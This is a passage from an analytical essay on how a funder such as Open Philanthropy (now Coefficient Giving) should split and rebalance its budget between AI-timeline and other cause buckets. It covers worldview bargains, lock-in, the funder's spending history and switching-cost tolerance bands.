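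The post does allow for bargains over time. A utilitarian theory might give way at dinner to a theory on which eating meat is very wrong, in return for more charity work later. Bargains can also stop worldviews from working against each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. If she divides her money between fertility treatment and contraception, the two gifts cancel out, and buying malaria nets would be better on both theories.

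Open Philanthropy went further and considered honouring agreements that the worldviews would have made before anyone knew which causes would prove important, neglected and tractable, even though no such agreements had been made. For example, the long-termist buckets would get more if global catastrophic risks turned out larger than one might reasonably have expected before looking into them. Open Philanthropy called these "fairness agreements" and described itself as "quite unsettled" about how to identify them in practice.

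An imaginary agreement has no written record of what each side expected. Suppose a funder in 2026 wants to honour the deal that its two timeline camps would have made in 2018, and the short-timeline camp would have put an 80% chance on AI reaching today's level by now. If the funder decides that the long-timeline camp would have said 20%, the short-timeline share rises from 20% to 50%. If it decides on 40%, the share rises only to 33%. A funder that already knows what it wants to spend can probably justify it by choosing a past expectation that fits.

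Worldviews can also bet explicitly, by agreeing on a split now and on how later events will change it. They can also lend to each other, as the timeline teams do in the two-year example. Loans to AI work tend to be bets as well. For example, a worldview focused on AI might borrow money from global health now and promise to repay a larger sum if rapid progress doesn't come.

### When a repayment is worth nothing

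Suppose a global health team lends an AI team $10 million for five years. Suppose also that a dollar will do as much good then as now if transformative AI hasn't arrived, and no good if it has. If the health team thinks there is a 10% chance that transformative AI will arrive within the five years, it needs at least $11.1 million back. If the AI team thinks the chance is 60%, it sees only a 40% chance that the money it repays could have done any good, so it would promise up to $25 million. Both teams would therefore accept any repayment between $11.1 million and $25 million.

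The gap between those two figures comes entirely from the disagreement about timelines. If the health team also thought there was a 60% chance, it would need $25 million, and there would be nothing to gain from the loan. The loan is therefore a bet on timelines, so the objection about spurious unanimity applies to it. If the foundation gives a 60% chance, it should reject a repayment of $15 million, even if its health team is pleased with the terms, because it would expect the health team to lose $10 million of useful money now and get back $6 million.

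### Default, disputes and false reports

Critch and Russell thought that open bets might make negotiations more successful, provided the parties remained willing to keep to the contract after the bets were settled. The losing party has a reason to break it. In the timeline example, the long-timeline team has lost $30 million and may still think its grants are the best use of the money, since it always gave the advance a 20% chance. An AI team that owes money to global health might discover a new pandemic threat and sincerely judge it more important than the debt. The event that makes a team lose can also leave it unable to pay. If AI progress stalls, donors may abandon the field just as the AI team's repayment comes due.

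A single foundation can easily enforce a deal between worldviews because it controls both budgets and can pay out the agreed shares. Separate donors have no one to do this. But no one holds the foundation itself to the deal. At Open Philanthropy, the funders of Good Ventures made the final decision on how to divide their capital, so a deal would have lasted only as long as they wanted it to. Happier Lives Institute points out that in ordinary bargaining, too, the stronger party can force the weaker one to do what it wants.

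A team that lends money to another can lose even if it is repaid. Suppose a health team with $50 million a year lends $10 million to an AI team, which uses the money to hire researchers and attract new donors. The AI team does so well that the foundation becomes more confident in the AI team's worldview and cuts the health team's budget to $40 million the next year. The repayment brings the health team back to $50 million that year, which it would have had without the loan, but it is still $10 million short from the first year.

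If the foundation cut the health team's share only because of outside evidence, the loan didn't contribute to the cut. It did if the loan helped the AI team succeed and that success made the team's worldview look more credible. The health team could ask the foundation to guarantee its share until the AI team repays the loan, but then the foundation couldn't respond to real evidence in the meantime.

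Both sides also have to agree on whether the trigger has been met. Open Philanthropy's trigger is an estimate of risk over the next century. Nobody can observe that risk, so staff would have to estimate it, and they might include people whose budgets depended on the result.

AI milestones are more concrete but still leave room for argument. Suppose two teams had bet in August 2026 on whether AI would be speeding up progress at a leading company at least 1.7-fold by November. Either team could have claimed victory, because METR's central estimates for Anthropic work out to about 1.7 and its lower estimate to about 1.3, and outsiders can't check the redacted evidence. A bet on METR's time horizons would have needed to specify the benchmark version.

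Critch warned that parties might also misstate their beliefs to gain influence. In the budget example, the long-timeline team would gain by claiming that it gave the advance a 50% chance instead of 20%. If the advance appeared, the team would keep 71% of the budget instead of 50%. If it didn't, the team would get 91% instead of 94%. By its real estimate, the team has an 80% chance of losing three points and a 20% chance of saving 21, so it expects a net gain.

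Beygelzimer and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that traders ignore their own effect on the price. That is reasonable in a large market, but not when two teams hold the whole budget. A funder could reduce the problem by taking the probabilities from forecasts that the teams published before anyone proposed a bet.

### Combining advice instead of credences

A worldview that predicts events well may still lead to poor decisions. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Ngo (2022) proposed that people who can't merge several worldviews into one should work out the policy that each one supports and then combine the policies, instead of averaging the worldviews' credences.

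He gave the example of someone deciding whether to apply to MIT. On one worldview, the person will very likely get in and very likely regret going. On another, the person has almost no chance of getting in but would very likely be happy there. Averaging the probabilities of getting in and of being happy there separately suggests a fair chance of a fairly good outcome, although on both worldviews it would be a mistake to put much effort into the application.

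A funder can make the same mistake with timelines. Suppose one adviser gives short timelines an 80% chance, and urgent grants a 10% chance of helping if timelines are short. Another gives short timelines a 10% chance, and urgent grants an 80% chance of helping if timelines are short. Both advisers therefore give urgent grants an 8% chance of helping. If the funder averages their answers to each question, it gets 45% and 45%, which multiply to about 20%, two and a half times either adviser's estimate.

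Under Ngo's approach, the funder would judge how useful each worldview's advice has been and identify the decisions that matter most under each worldview. It would then look for a combined policy that gives each worldview more influence over those decisions. Giving each a share of the budget is one simple way to do this. Ngo acknowledged that track records of advice are scarcer than track records of predictions, and suggested using predictions as a rough guide. He would give more credit for being early and right about the direction of events than for exact calibration, since a worldview that produces overconfident predictions may still rank the options correctly.

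This differs from the theorem, in which a worldview gains weight in exact proportion to how well it predicted events. A team that forecasts AI progress accurately but chooses poor grants would gain money under Critch and Russell's rule, though it might not under Ngo's. Ngo still saw a close connection between the two ideas. He imagined worldviews bargaining before they know which possible world they are in, each giving up influence in worlds it thinks unlikely in return for influence in worlds it thinks more likely. He called the details an open problem. He accepted that ideal bargaining would require the worldviews to understand each other very well, which his approach was meant to make unnecessary, and that they might threaten each other. But he thought people could still manage simple negotiations over a handful of decisions.

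One reader objected that the approach never asks why a worldview's predictions succeed or fail. Most worldviews, the reader argued, make strong claims about only a few things, so they seldom conflict. When they do, people should examine how each one works and where it stops applying. Until then, they should accept that one of them is wrong and that they don't yet know which. Ngo agreed that examining the worldviews this way works better when people can do it, but he was concerned with people who have to decide before they have had time to.

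A funder can often resolve disagreements between timeline buckets by comparing the models that forecasters publish. In 2026, for example, Kokotajlo and Lifland differed partly over how quickly AI time horizons were doubling, and partly over how much to allow for mistakes in a model they shared. A funder can investigate both questions and settle on one forecast, and then has little need for a bargain between timeline teams. Comparing models helps less when a global health team and an AI team disagree about what matters, because they could accept the same forecast and still want to spend the money differently.

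## How do shares become locked in, and what does moving money cost?

A funder that has settled on one forecast and knows what share it implies may still be unable to spend that way. In the $100 million example, moving $30 million to short-timeline work was only a calculation. At a real foundation, some of that money already pays salaries at long-timeline organisations, and there may be nobody ready to spend it on short-timeline work. Lock-in means that past commitments make a share hard to change even when the funder thinks it is wrong.

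### What holds a share in place

A foundation that reserves money for a cause hires people who know the cause. They can judge grants within it well, but they are poor judges of how large its budget should be, because their work depends on the answer and few people apply to run a programme they doubt. A programme officer facing a cut can, in good faith, list excellent grants that would end. Nobody can produce a similar list for a larger short-timeline budget until the foundation has hired someone to look for those grants.

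Working in one bucket may also shape what people believe about the others. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, spent most of his earlier years there on global health and wellbeing. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he recalls being glad that colleagues worked on AI risk while doubting that the work was as important or tractable as they thought. He says he began each of the last few years thinking that AI progress wouldn't necessarily slow down, but "on some level expecting that it probably would". However, he may have chosen to work on global health because he already had doubts about the AI work.

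Research tends to stay inside its bucket too. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025) cites a GiveWell review which found that chlorinating water cuts deaths among children under five by 12%. That finding can justify moving money from one health programme to another, but it doesn't help decide whether health should get more than AI. If every team pays for research of this kind, the funder learns a lot about which grants to make but nothing new about what the shares should be. Even within AI, Berger's 2026 letter describes a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety and a plan for funding it. Several of the staff best placed to bridge that gap, including Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, left in 2025.

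Multi-year commitments limit how quickly a funder can move money. Suppose the $100 million funder spends its $80 million of long-timeline money on three-year grants, a third of which expire each year. About $27 million becomes available annually, so moving $30 million takes a little over a year. With five-year grants, $16 million becomes available annually and the move takes nearly two years. In both cases the funder has to refuse every renewal until the move is complete, however good the grantee.

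Donors can also lock in shares. Funders other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and more than $200 million of just over $1 billion in 2025. Several of them had joined Good Ventures in a four-year, $104 million fund against lead poisoning, and that money can't be moved when AI forecasts change. The foundation could move its own flexible money from lead to AI, but the other lead donors would then have unintentionally paid for AI grants. Berger wrote that treating partners' money as interchangeable would do them a disservice, and that the organisation did not yet have clear principles for handling the problem beyond being open with donors.

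Implicit commitments may be the hardest to undo. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding a few sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, and said it would not expand into new causes by default. According to users of the Effective Altruism Forum, these included wild animal welfare, work on farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, and research on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration. The farm animal budget stayed the same size because money from the abandoned strategies went to others within it. Even a cut this small relative to the whole portfolio can take away most of a small field's income. Berger apologised to the affected grantees and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

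New evidence about the causes played little part in the decision. Dustin Moskovitz explained that every cause took some of his energy, and that defending grants he wasn't convinced by took more. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds.

Dependence on a funder can also sustain itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs the AI safety organisation Lightcone Infrastructure, said he had worked for years on projects to bring in other donors, and that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund them and discouraged him from pursuing them. Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. He wrote that when FTX began giving money away, a wider range of donors had already seemed to be arriving.

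### Does spreading money make it easier to move?

Karnofsky expected diversification to have the opposite effect. In his 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, he argued that working in many causes builds capacity in the form of trusted staff, stronger fields and accumulated knowledge. If some worldview looked much better ten years later, the funder could use that capacity to increase support for it quickly.

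The ten years have passed, and AI is the worldview that now looks much stronger. Karnofsky was largely right about grantees. In 2019 the funder gave its first $250,000 to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that began as a side project by some people linked to Stanford. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By 2026 it was running several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and it reported that over 80% of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a laboratory the funder helped to start, received $36 million in November 2025. Without a decade of small grants, far fewer organisations would have been able to use sums like that.

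The funder had an AI bucket but not enough staff to enlarge it. Cotra, who had managed its technical AI safety grants, decided in 2024 to focus on tracking AI capabilities. A search for a senior outside replacement failed, and Peter Favaloro took over late that year. For years, no one had been clearly responsible for work on protecting AI models from theft, although the funder had recognised early that it was important.

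Karnofsky's argument also applies only to growth. Specialists know where a bucket's money should go, which makes the bucket easier to expand but harder to shrink. A funder with experts in every cause can probably respond faster when its total budget is rising than when it has to move money from one team to another.

### Open Philanthropy's AI money, 2015 to 2026

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists did. By early 2024 it had given about $336 million to AI safety, or 12% of its $2.8 billion in total grants.

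Funding shrank in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. FTX's Future Fund, started in February 2022, had given AI safety roughly $32 million by August, but FTX went bankrupt that November. The falling price of Meta shares had already shrunk Moskovitz's fortune. Open Philanthropy paused most new long-termist commitments while honouring existing ones, then resumed with a higher bar. About 40% of its long-termist grant dollars from the previous 18 months would have cleared the new bar, and another 30% might have under certain conditions. Standards rose because many more projects needed money from one funder, in the same months that people were coming to believe, because of ChatGPT, that AI was moving faster.

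When Berger became sole chief executive in early 2023, a forum user asked whether long-termist giving would now decline. Moskovitz answered that he expected it to increase because the funder was "currently underfunding x-risk even without longtermism math", meaning that existential risks deserved more money even if future generations were given no extra weight. His two reasons were that the FTX fund had disappeared and that his own AI timelines had shortened over about five years. He added that the previous year's spending had fallen short of the full theoretical budget. He and three others, including Cari Tuna, had always made this decision together.

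For nearly two years, the funder's spending hardly followed. Its AI safety grants totaled about $46 million in 2023. An outside count covering part of 2024 found that its technical grants had fallen since their 2022 peak, by about 80% excluding money for testing what AI models can do. Large multi-year grants also make annual totals uneven, but the full-year figure was not much better. The funder put its technical AI safety giving for 2024 at $46 million, while *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which seems to count somewhat more broadly, gives $63.6 million.

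Berger later called that rate "too slow". He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. On the second point, he thought the organisation had not adjusted quickly enough to how AI progress was changing the returns to technical work. Researchers could now test on real models the dangers they had previously only theorised about.

The next two years looked very different. The 2026 figures come mostly from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published around September.

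| Year | Technical AI safety | AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity | All giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million | $30 million | Roughly $650 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million | $65 million | Over $1 billion |
| 2026 | No separate figure | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by about September | About $2 billion expected |

The 2024 total is an estimate based on the funder's statement that giving rose by over 50% in 2025. On these numbers, AI's share of the budget rose from about a quarter in 2024 to a third in 2025 and a half in 2026. The 2026 increase may be overstated, because the funder may count a multi-year grant in full in the year it commits the money.

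In 2026, Coefficient Giving committed money to AI and biosecurity faster than it had expected. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations that would need large sums only in 2027 and 2028. In August alone, AI commitments totalled $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Request for proposals biosecurity* (2026) projected that the biosecurity team would direct more than $100 million during the year, and the team had exceeded that figure by half with months left.

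Larger grants explain much of the increase. In 2025 the technical team placed $157 million through more than 200 grants, an average of under $800,000. In 2026 a single grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The funder also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Less checking is a drawback of moving quickly, and it will be years before anyone can tell how serious it is. The funder says it still turns down good proposals and that staff time remains the main limit on its impact.

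Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for the hurry. First, many experts now think transformative AI may come within a few years. The head of its catastrophic-risk work has also moved toward shorter timelines, largely because of progress in capabilities, AI systems that write code with little supervision, revenue growth at AI companies and daily use of the technology. Second, the funder expects a wave of new donors and wants to have larger organisations ready for them. It made a similar argument when it increased its commitment to GiveWell.

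All this happened without cuts elsewhere, because total giving tripled and the rest of the budget grew from roughly $480 million in 2024 to about $1 billion in 2026. If the total had stayed at $650 million, raising AI from a quarter to a half would have meant taking about $157 million from everything else, a cut of a third. The episode shows that a growing funder can change its shares quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about a funder with a fixed budget, whose health and animal teams would have faced cuts.

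### Slow beliefs or slow budgets?

In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, asked the forum to check a charge he had been making in private. He believed that Open Philanthropy and its allies, particularly at Oxford, had wrongly held long timelines and underestimated the chance of ruin. In his account, these beliefs determined what got funded, and Open Philanthropy promoted them at the expense of better ones.

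Yudkowsky's main evidence was Cotra's 2020 forecast, with its median about 30 years away, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk from power-seeking AI at around 5%. He recalled staff telling him in person that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on the view these represented. He said anyone who disagreed had to show that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines or greater fears had actually directed substantial funding. Tolerating dissent in conversation or conceding a 10% chance of AI by 2036 would not count.

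The part of the charge about Oxford looks weakest. In 2017, eight staff at the university's Future of Humanity Institute each wrote down a full probability distribution for when AGI would arrive, without seeing the others'. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, with five of the eight between 2032 and 2035. The middle value was 2034, only 17 years away.

One reply said that many of the funder's staff had medians under 30 years and put the risk above 10%. It said many also thought they could do more good in worlds where AI came soon and was dangerous, so most of the AI safety money was aimed at those worlds. If so, the median forecast is a poor guide to where the money went, because staff were weighing a timeline's leverage as well as its likelihood. But the reply rests on its writer's recollection of what colleagues thought, and the writer was unsure how to measure the claim, whereas Yudkowsky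 had asked for demonstrated power over money.

Davidson's forecasting model, which gave earlier dates than Cotra's, is firmer evidence of what the funder believed. An engineer who worked on the model said the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that Davidson spent the following year adding features, answering reviewers and testing the results. The report came out two months after ChatGPT. So the funder had paid for work pointing to shorter timelines, and largely accepted it, before the public did, but its publications did not yet show this.

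Luke Muehlhauser, who heads its AI governance team, has also written that since 2010 he has believed, based on his own reasoning, that building superintelligence under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, though he was less sure once he allowed for other people's opinions. So at least one senior grantmaker shared much of Yudkowsky's fear, but this doesn't establish how far that fear shaped the grants.

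Other recollections support Yudkowsky. One person described a private talk in 2018 at which two advisers close to the funder said they took short timelines seriously. The advisers insisted on confidentiality because they worried that saying so publicly would draw more people into building AI. If that was common, the published forecasts gave later dates than insiders believed, and outsiders who relied on them were misled. Yudkowsky also pointed out that when Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its mind, all the prize money went to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk.

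The funder was still less wrong than most. In 2022, superforecasters expected the largest AI training runs of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra's report had projected $1 billion runs in 2025. But Yudkowsky's complaint was about how the funder's judgement compared with the truth, not with other people's judgement.

The public evidence can't settle how much more the funder would have spent before ChatGPT if it had expected shorter timelines. The evidence for the period afterwards is clearer. By early 2023, its main donor had already moved towards shorter timelines and expected to spend more on existential risk, but large increases came only in 2025. Slowness to update timelines can't explain that delay. A shortage of people to make the grants and an outdated belief about what technical research could achieve explain it better. Berger's own expectation that progress would slow probably contributed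 too.

A two-year delay matters more as the forecast gets shorter. It would use up half the remaining time for a funder whose median is now four years away, compared with about a fifteenth when the median was 30 years away.

### What sudden change costs

Organisations that give advice can change priorities faster than those that give money. In spring 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which had steered people towards a range of global problems, announced that it would focus on helping the transition to AGI go well. It kept its existing material on other problems online but planned to put most new effort into AI. Nobody lost a grant, and the change mainly hurt readers interested in other causes, who could expect less new advice.

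A funder does more damage when it leaves a field that depends mainly on its money. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private funder of work on nuclear security, announced that it would wind down that programme after deciding that the programme's central goal was out of reach. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the risk of nuclear war returned to the news while the field was looking for replacement money. MacArthur's reasoning may have been sound on the evidence it had, but experts find other jobs when grants stop, and a funder that later changes its mind can't hire them all back at once. Long-timeline work could lose its experts in the same way if several funders leave together because of one set of forecasts.

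Rapid growth also causes problems when it ends. The US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. Universities hired researchers and built laboratories in response. Then the budget stayed nearly flat and lost value to inflation, while the larger workforce kept applying for grants. The proportion of applications funded fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006.

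When a funder makes multi-year grants, it has less money for new ones once its budget stops growing, even if the budget doesn't shrink. Suppose a funder pays every grant in equal instalments over four years, and its budget has long grown by 15% a year and is now $200 million. Grants from the previous three years take up about $139 million, leaving $61 million for new ones. The next year, the budget stays at $200 million. The grants that have just expired were awarded when the budget was much smaller, so they free up only about $40 million for new grants, a third less than the year before.

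AI safety has grown much faster than medical research did. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled in 2025 and are on course to nearly triple in 2026. It is giving more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. Both organisations will need grants of similar size around the end of the decade just to keep the staff they are now hiring. The expected new donors can take over some of the cost if they arrive. Otherwise, Coefficient Giving will have to choose between renewing its grants to the organisations it enlarged and funding anything new.

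The expected donors' money depends partly on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person consulted reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher themselves. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large AI safety donor, are heavily exposed to AI, as are employees of the AI companies. A commenter suggested that donors' losses might not matter much, because funding would be worth far less if the companies crashed.

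That may hold for short-timeline work, but not for long-timeline work. A crash would probably make late arrival more likely while leaving less money. Suppose a funder has $100 million a year, split evenly, when a crash cuts its income to $20 million and its credence in short timelines to 20%. The funder rightly raises the long-timeline share to 80%, but long-timeline work still gets only $16 million instead of $50 million, when it matters most. Changing the share can't make up for the lost income, but a funder could protect against the loss beforehand by holding the money meant for long-timeline work in assets that don't depend on AI.

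## How far must forecasts move before the shares should?

Moving money between buckets costs something, so a funder can know that its shares are slightly wrong and still do better by leaving them alone. It should move only when

yearly gain × years the gain will last > one-off cost of switching

The yearly gain is the loss the funder avoids by matching its share to its credence, as given by the formula for a stale share. The cost covers ended grants, new hires, staff time and rushed mistakes, and nobody has measured it well. For the funder with $100 million a year, suppose the cost is 0.3 in the same units as the loss, however much money moves. That is as bad as losing about a quarter of one year's budget.

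| New credence, starting from a 20% share | Yearly gain from moving | Years to repay the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.007 | About 40 |
| 30% | 0.028 | About 11 |
| 35% | 0.061 | About 5 |
| 40% | 0.105 | About 3 |
| 50% | 0.223 | About 1.3 |
| 80% | 0.832 | About 0.4 |

Changing the shares would recover its cost in 16 months if the funder's credence moved to 50%, but not until the 2060s if it moved only five points, to 25%. The funder should therefore ignore a five-point change unless it can move money at almost no cost.

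The gain from moving money lasts until transformative AI arrives, the funder moves the money again, or the date that separates short from long timelines passes. Volatile forecasts alone don't shorten this period. If the funder updates by Bayes' rule, its expected future credence equals its present one, so the expected gain in each later year stays the same.

### Why a fixed cost creates a band

The gain from moving a share shrinks with roughly the square of the gap between share and credence, while a fixed cost of moving stays the same. Each share therefore has a tolerance band, the range of credences around it where moving isn't worth the cost.

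Economists have studied the same problem in managing inventory. A shop that pays a fixed charge for every delivery should let its stock run down and then place a large order, instead of replacing each item as it sells. Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak set out this idea in 1951 in what economists call the (S, s) model. *Economic theory and the world of practice* reviews the model's history. *How Important Is Discrete Adjustment in Aggregate Fluctuations?*, by Caplin and Leahy, applies the idea to cars. Most people let a car wear out for years before replacing it, instead of changing it every day to suit the current value of their shareholdings.

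Altarovici, Muhle-Karbe and Soner (2013), in *Asymptotics for Fixed Transaction Costs*, derived the band mathematically for a portfolio split between a safe asset and a risky one, where the investor pays the same fee for every trade, whatever its size. The nearly optimal policy is to trade only when the risky share leaves a band around its ideal level, and then to return to the ideal in a single trade. With typical market figures, an ideal share of 52%, $5,000 of wealth and a $1 fee, the band runs from 45% to 59%. With $100,000 it runs from 49% to 55%. Doubling the fee widens the band as much as halving the investor's wealth does.

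The size of a funder's budget matters in the same way. A $26 million switching cost is a loss of 0.3 in log utility to a funder with $100 million a year, but only about 0.14 to one with $200 million. If the gain from switching will last five years, the first funder should leave a 20% share alone until its credence reaches 35%, and the second until its credence reaches 30%.

The band also depends on how long the gain will last.

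| Years the gain will last | Raise a 20% share if credence is above | Cut it if credence is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 11% |
| 5 | 35% | 8% |
| 3 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 44% | 2% |
| 1 | 55% | Never |

These figures treat the move as a single decision. A funder that expects to face the choice repeatedly has to choose a band that is neither so narrow that it switches too often nor so wide that it spends too long at the wrong share. In the formula that Altarovici and colleagues give for one risky asset, the best width is proportional to the fourth root of the fee, so halving the fee narrows the band by only about 16%. For a funder with a 50% share and a credence that typically moves 10 points a year, the same balance gives a band of about 30 points on either side and a move roughly once a decade. That policy is for a funder with decades ahead of it, but the fourth root helps other funders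 too, because it means a rough guess at the switching cost is enough to place the band.

### Fewer years to recover the cost

News that AI will come sooner makes short-timeline work more valuable but leaves less time to recover the cost of funding more of it. Suppose two funders each give short-timeline work a 20% share and now have 35% credence in short timelines. One defines "short" as within ten years and the other as within three. The first would gain 0.61 over ten years, twice the switching cost, so it should raise its share. The second would gain 0.18 over three years, less than the switching cost, so it should keep its share at 20%.

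New programmes also take time to start, and the funder gains nothing until they do. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders of AI safety initiatives, is aimed at problems that nobody has yet taken on, so founders have to set up organisations and hire people before the money achieves much. Suppose that takes a year, and that in the short case AI arrives within two years. A funder whose credence in the short case has risen from 20% to 50% then has one year of gain, worth 0.22, which is less than the cost of 0.3. If existing organisations could use the money at once, the funder would have two years of gain, worth 0.45, and should move. When the expected date is close, a funder may therefore be right to expand the groups it already supports and wrong to start new ones.

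Part of the cost matters less as short timelines become more likely. Suppose that 0.1 of the 0.3 is staff time, which the funder spends whenever AI arrives, and that 0.2 is damage to long-timeline organisations, which matters only if AI comes late. At 50% credence in short timelines, the expected cost is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, which the funder recovers in about 11 months instead of 16. At 80%, the cost falls to 0.14, which the funder recovers in two months. The lower cost helps a funder that is nearly sure AI is coming soon, but does little for one at 35%, which still faces most of the cost and gains little each year.

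### Four ways to decide when to move

A funder could recalculate its budget shares every day, but most would prefer a standing rule. The options are scheduled reviews, a tolerance band, triggers named in advance, and partial moves. Two episodes show how they differ.

Suppose a funder followed Ajeya Cotra's forecast, drew the line between short and long timelines at 2036, and gave short-timeline work 15% of its budget. Her August 2022 revision raised the funder's credence in short timelines to 35%. Moving the share would have gained 0.12 a year, enough to repay the cost of moving in two and a half years. About 14 years remained until 2036, so the funder should have moved. If it had drawn the line at 2050 and held a 50% share, its credence would have risen to 60%, and moving would have taken 15 years to repay its cost.

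Suppose a funder followed Eli Lifland's forecasts in 2026 and treated an automated coder before 2030 as the short case. His medians suggest a probability for that case of perhaps 35% in January, 45% in April and 50% in August, and 80% is a reasonable guess after the November revision. If the funder had 35% of its budget on the short case, the gain from moving the share, counted over the time left before 2030, was about 0.08 in April, 0.16 in August and 1.3 in November, so only the November gain exceeded 0.3.

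**Scheduled reviews.** A funder that reviewed its shares every January would have responded to Cotra's 2022 revision after five months. In January 2026 it would have found the AI Futures Project's forecasts at their latest point of the year, just after a new model had pushed them back, and it would not have reviewed them again until January 2027. A funder that reviewed its shares every three years from 2018 would have done so in 2021, 2024 and 2027, so it would have waited more than a year to act on Cotra's revision.

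The interval between reviews need not be constant. *Optimal Rebalancing Frequencies for Multidimensional Portfolios* (2015) studies investors who hold many assets and pay costs in proportion to what they trade. Calculating the exact band is infeasible in this case. The investors return to their ideal portfolio on set dates, each time choosing the next date based on market conditions. A funder with several buckets could do the same, reviewing every two years when forecasts are steady and every quarter when they aren't. Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively plan quarterly updates, so a funder reviewing quarterly would have new forecasts to consider.

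A funder with a tolerance band would have changed its shares at once in 2022. In 2026 it would have kept them unchanged through the April and August revisions and changed them in November. This matches the switching rule's recommendation because the band is another form of that rule. The band's weakness is that someone has to state the funder's current credence. Open Philanthropy had no house view on AI timelines, and a funder without one can't tell whether it has left the band.

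A funder can set **triggers in advance** by writing down an observable event and the budget change that will follow it. The result depends on which event it chooses. A funder that had promised to change its shares once Cotra gave transformative AI a 30% chance by 2036 would have done so in August 2022, although the largest reason for her revision was a lower bar for what counted as transformative. A funder waiting for strong AI sales would probably have kept its shares the same, since companies had been slower to sell AI products than Cotra expected.

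In 2026 a funder might have used METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to decide when to move its budget shares. With a threshold of three hours, Anthropic's Mythos preview would have triggered the move in May, by a margin of six minutes. It would not have done so with a threshold of 3.4 hours, the figure the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected by the end of the year. Under the switching rule, May was too early to move, though the November evidence would soon have justified it.

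A funder can track a whole scenario instead of a single forecast number. In August the AI Futures Project compared events with its *AI 2027* scenario and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, depending on the measures and how it averaged them. At 75% of that pace an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo estimated that at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. The scenario was less accurate about mid-2026, when it had China's government merging the country's AI projects. As far as the group knew, that hadn't happened. A funder could write a similar scenario and set a budget for each pace of progress, provided it also fixed the averaging method beforehand.

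A trigger can also be a reason to restore long-timeline work. One example is the crash in AI companies' value that Chen asked about, which would be easy to recognise.

A funder that moves its shares halfway to the new target gets most of the benefit, because the largest gaps do the most harm. In 2022, moving from 15% to 25% instead of 35% would have removed about four-fifths of the loss. Whether a partial move is wise depends on how the cost of changing shares is determined. If every change costs 0.3 whatever its size, a halfway move costs as much as a full one, and the funder may have to pay again to finish the job. If the cost rises with the amount moved or the speed of moving, a smaller or slower move costs less.

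In *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs*, Gârleanu and Pedersen find that the best strategy is to trade only part of the way towards the current aim and to set that aim "in front of the target". *Rebalancing with Linear and Quadratic Costs* (2014) describes investors whose costs rise with the speed of trading. If they face no other cost, they should trade at a rate roughly proportional to their distance from the ideal portfolio, slowing as they approach it. A Bayesian can't predict which way its own credence will move, so it can't aim in front of it. But it can foresee the year when doctoral training will become too slow to be worth funding, and start cutting that budget a little earlier.

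A partial shift in the budget can be too small to be useful. Open Philanthropy guessed that in some policy causes it might take about $20 million a year to be a "major player" able to attract top staff and grantees. If short-timeline work has a similar minimum, adding $5 million a year to a new area may achieve almost nothing.

| Rule | August 2022 (15% share, credence rises to 35%) | 2026 (35% share, credence reaches 80% in November) |
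|---|---|---|
| Review every January | Moves to 35% in January 2023 | No change in January 2026; moves in January 2027 |
| Tolerance band | Moves to 35% at once | No change until November, then moves to 80% |
| Trigger | Moves at once if tied to a 30% forecast; probably not if tied to sales | Moves in May if tied to a three-hour time horizon |
| Half the gap at each revision | Moves to 25% at once | 40% in April, 45% in August, about 63% in November |

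For a funder with real switching costs, the band does best in both episodes. The halfway rule does worst in 2026 if each change carries the full fixed cost, because its three changes would cost 0.9 and neither of the first two was worth making. The best practical arrangement is probably a band checked at frequent reviews, plus one or two triggers that prompt an extra review. The funder then needs a new credence only a few times a year, and a benchmark result that passes its threshold by six minutes would not by itself move millions of dollars.

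### Smoothing and inertia

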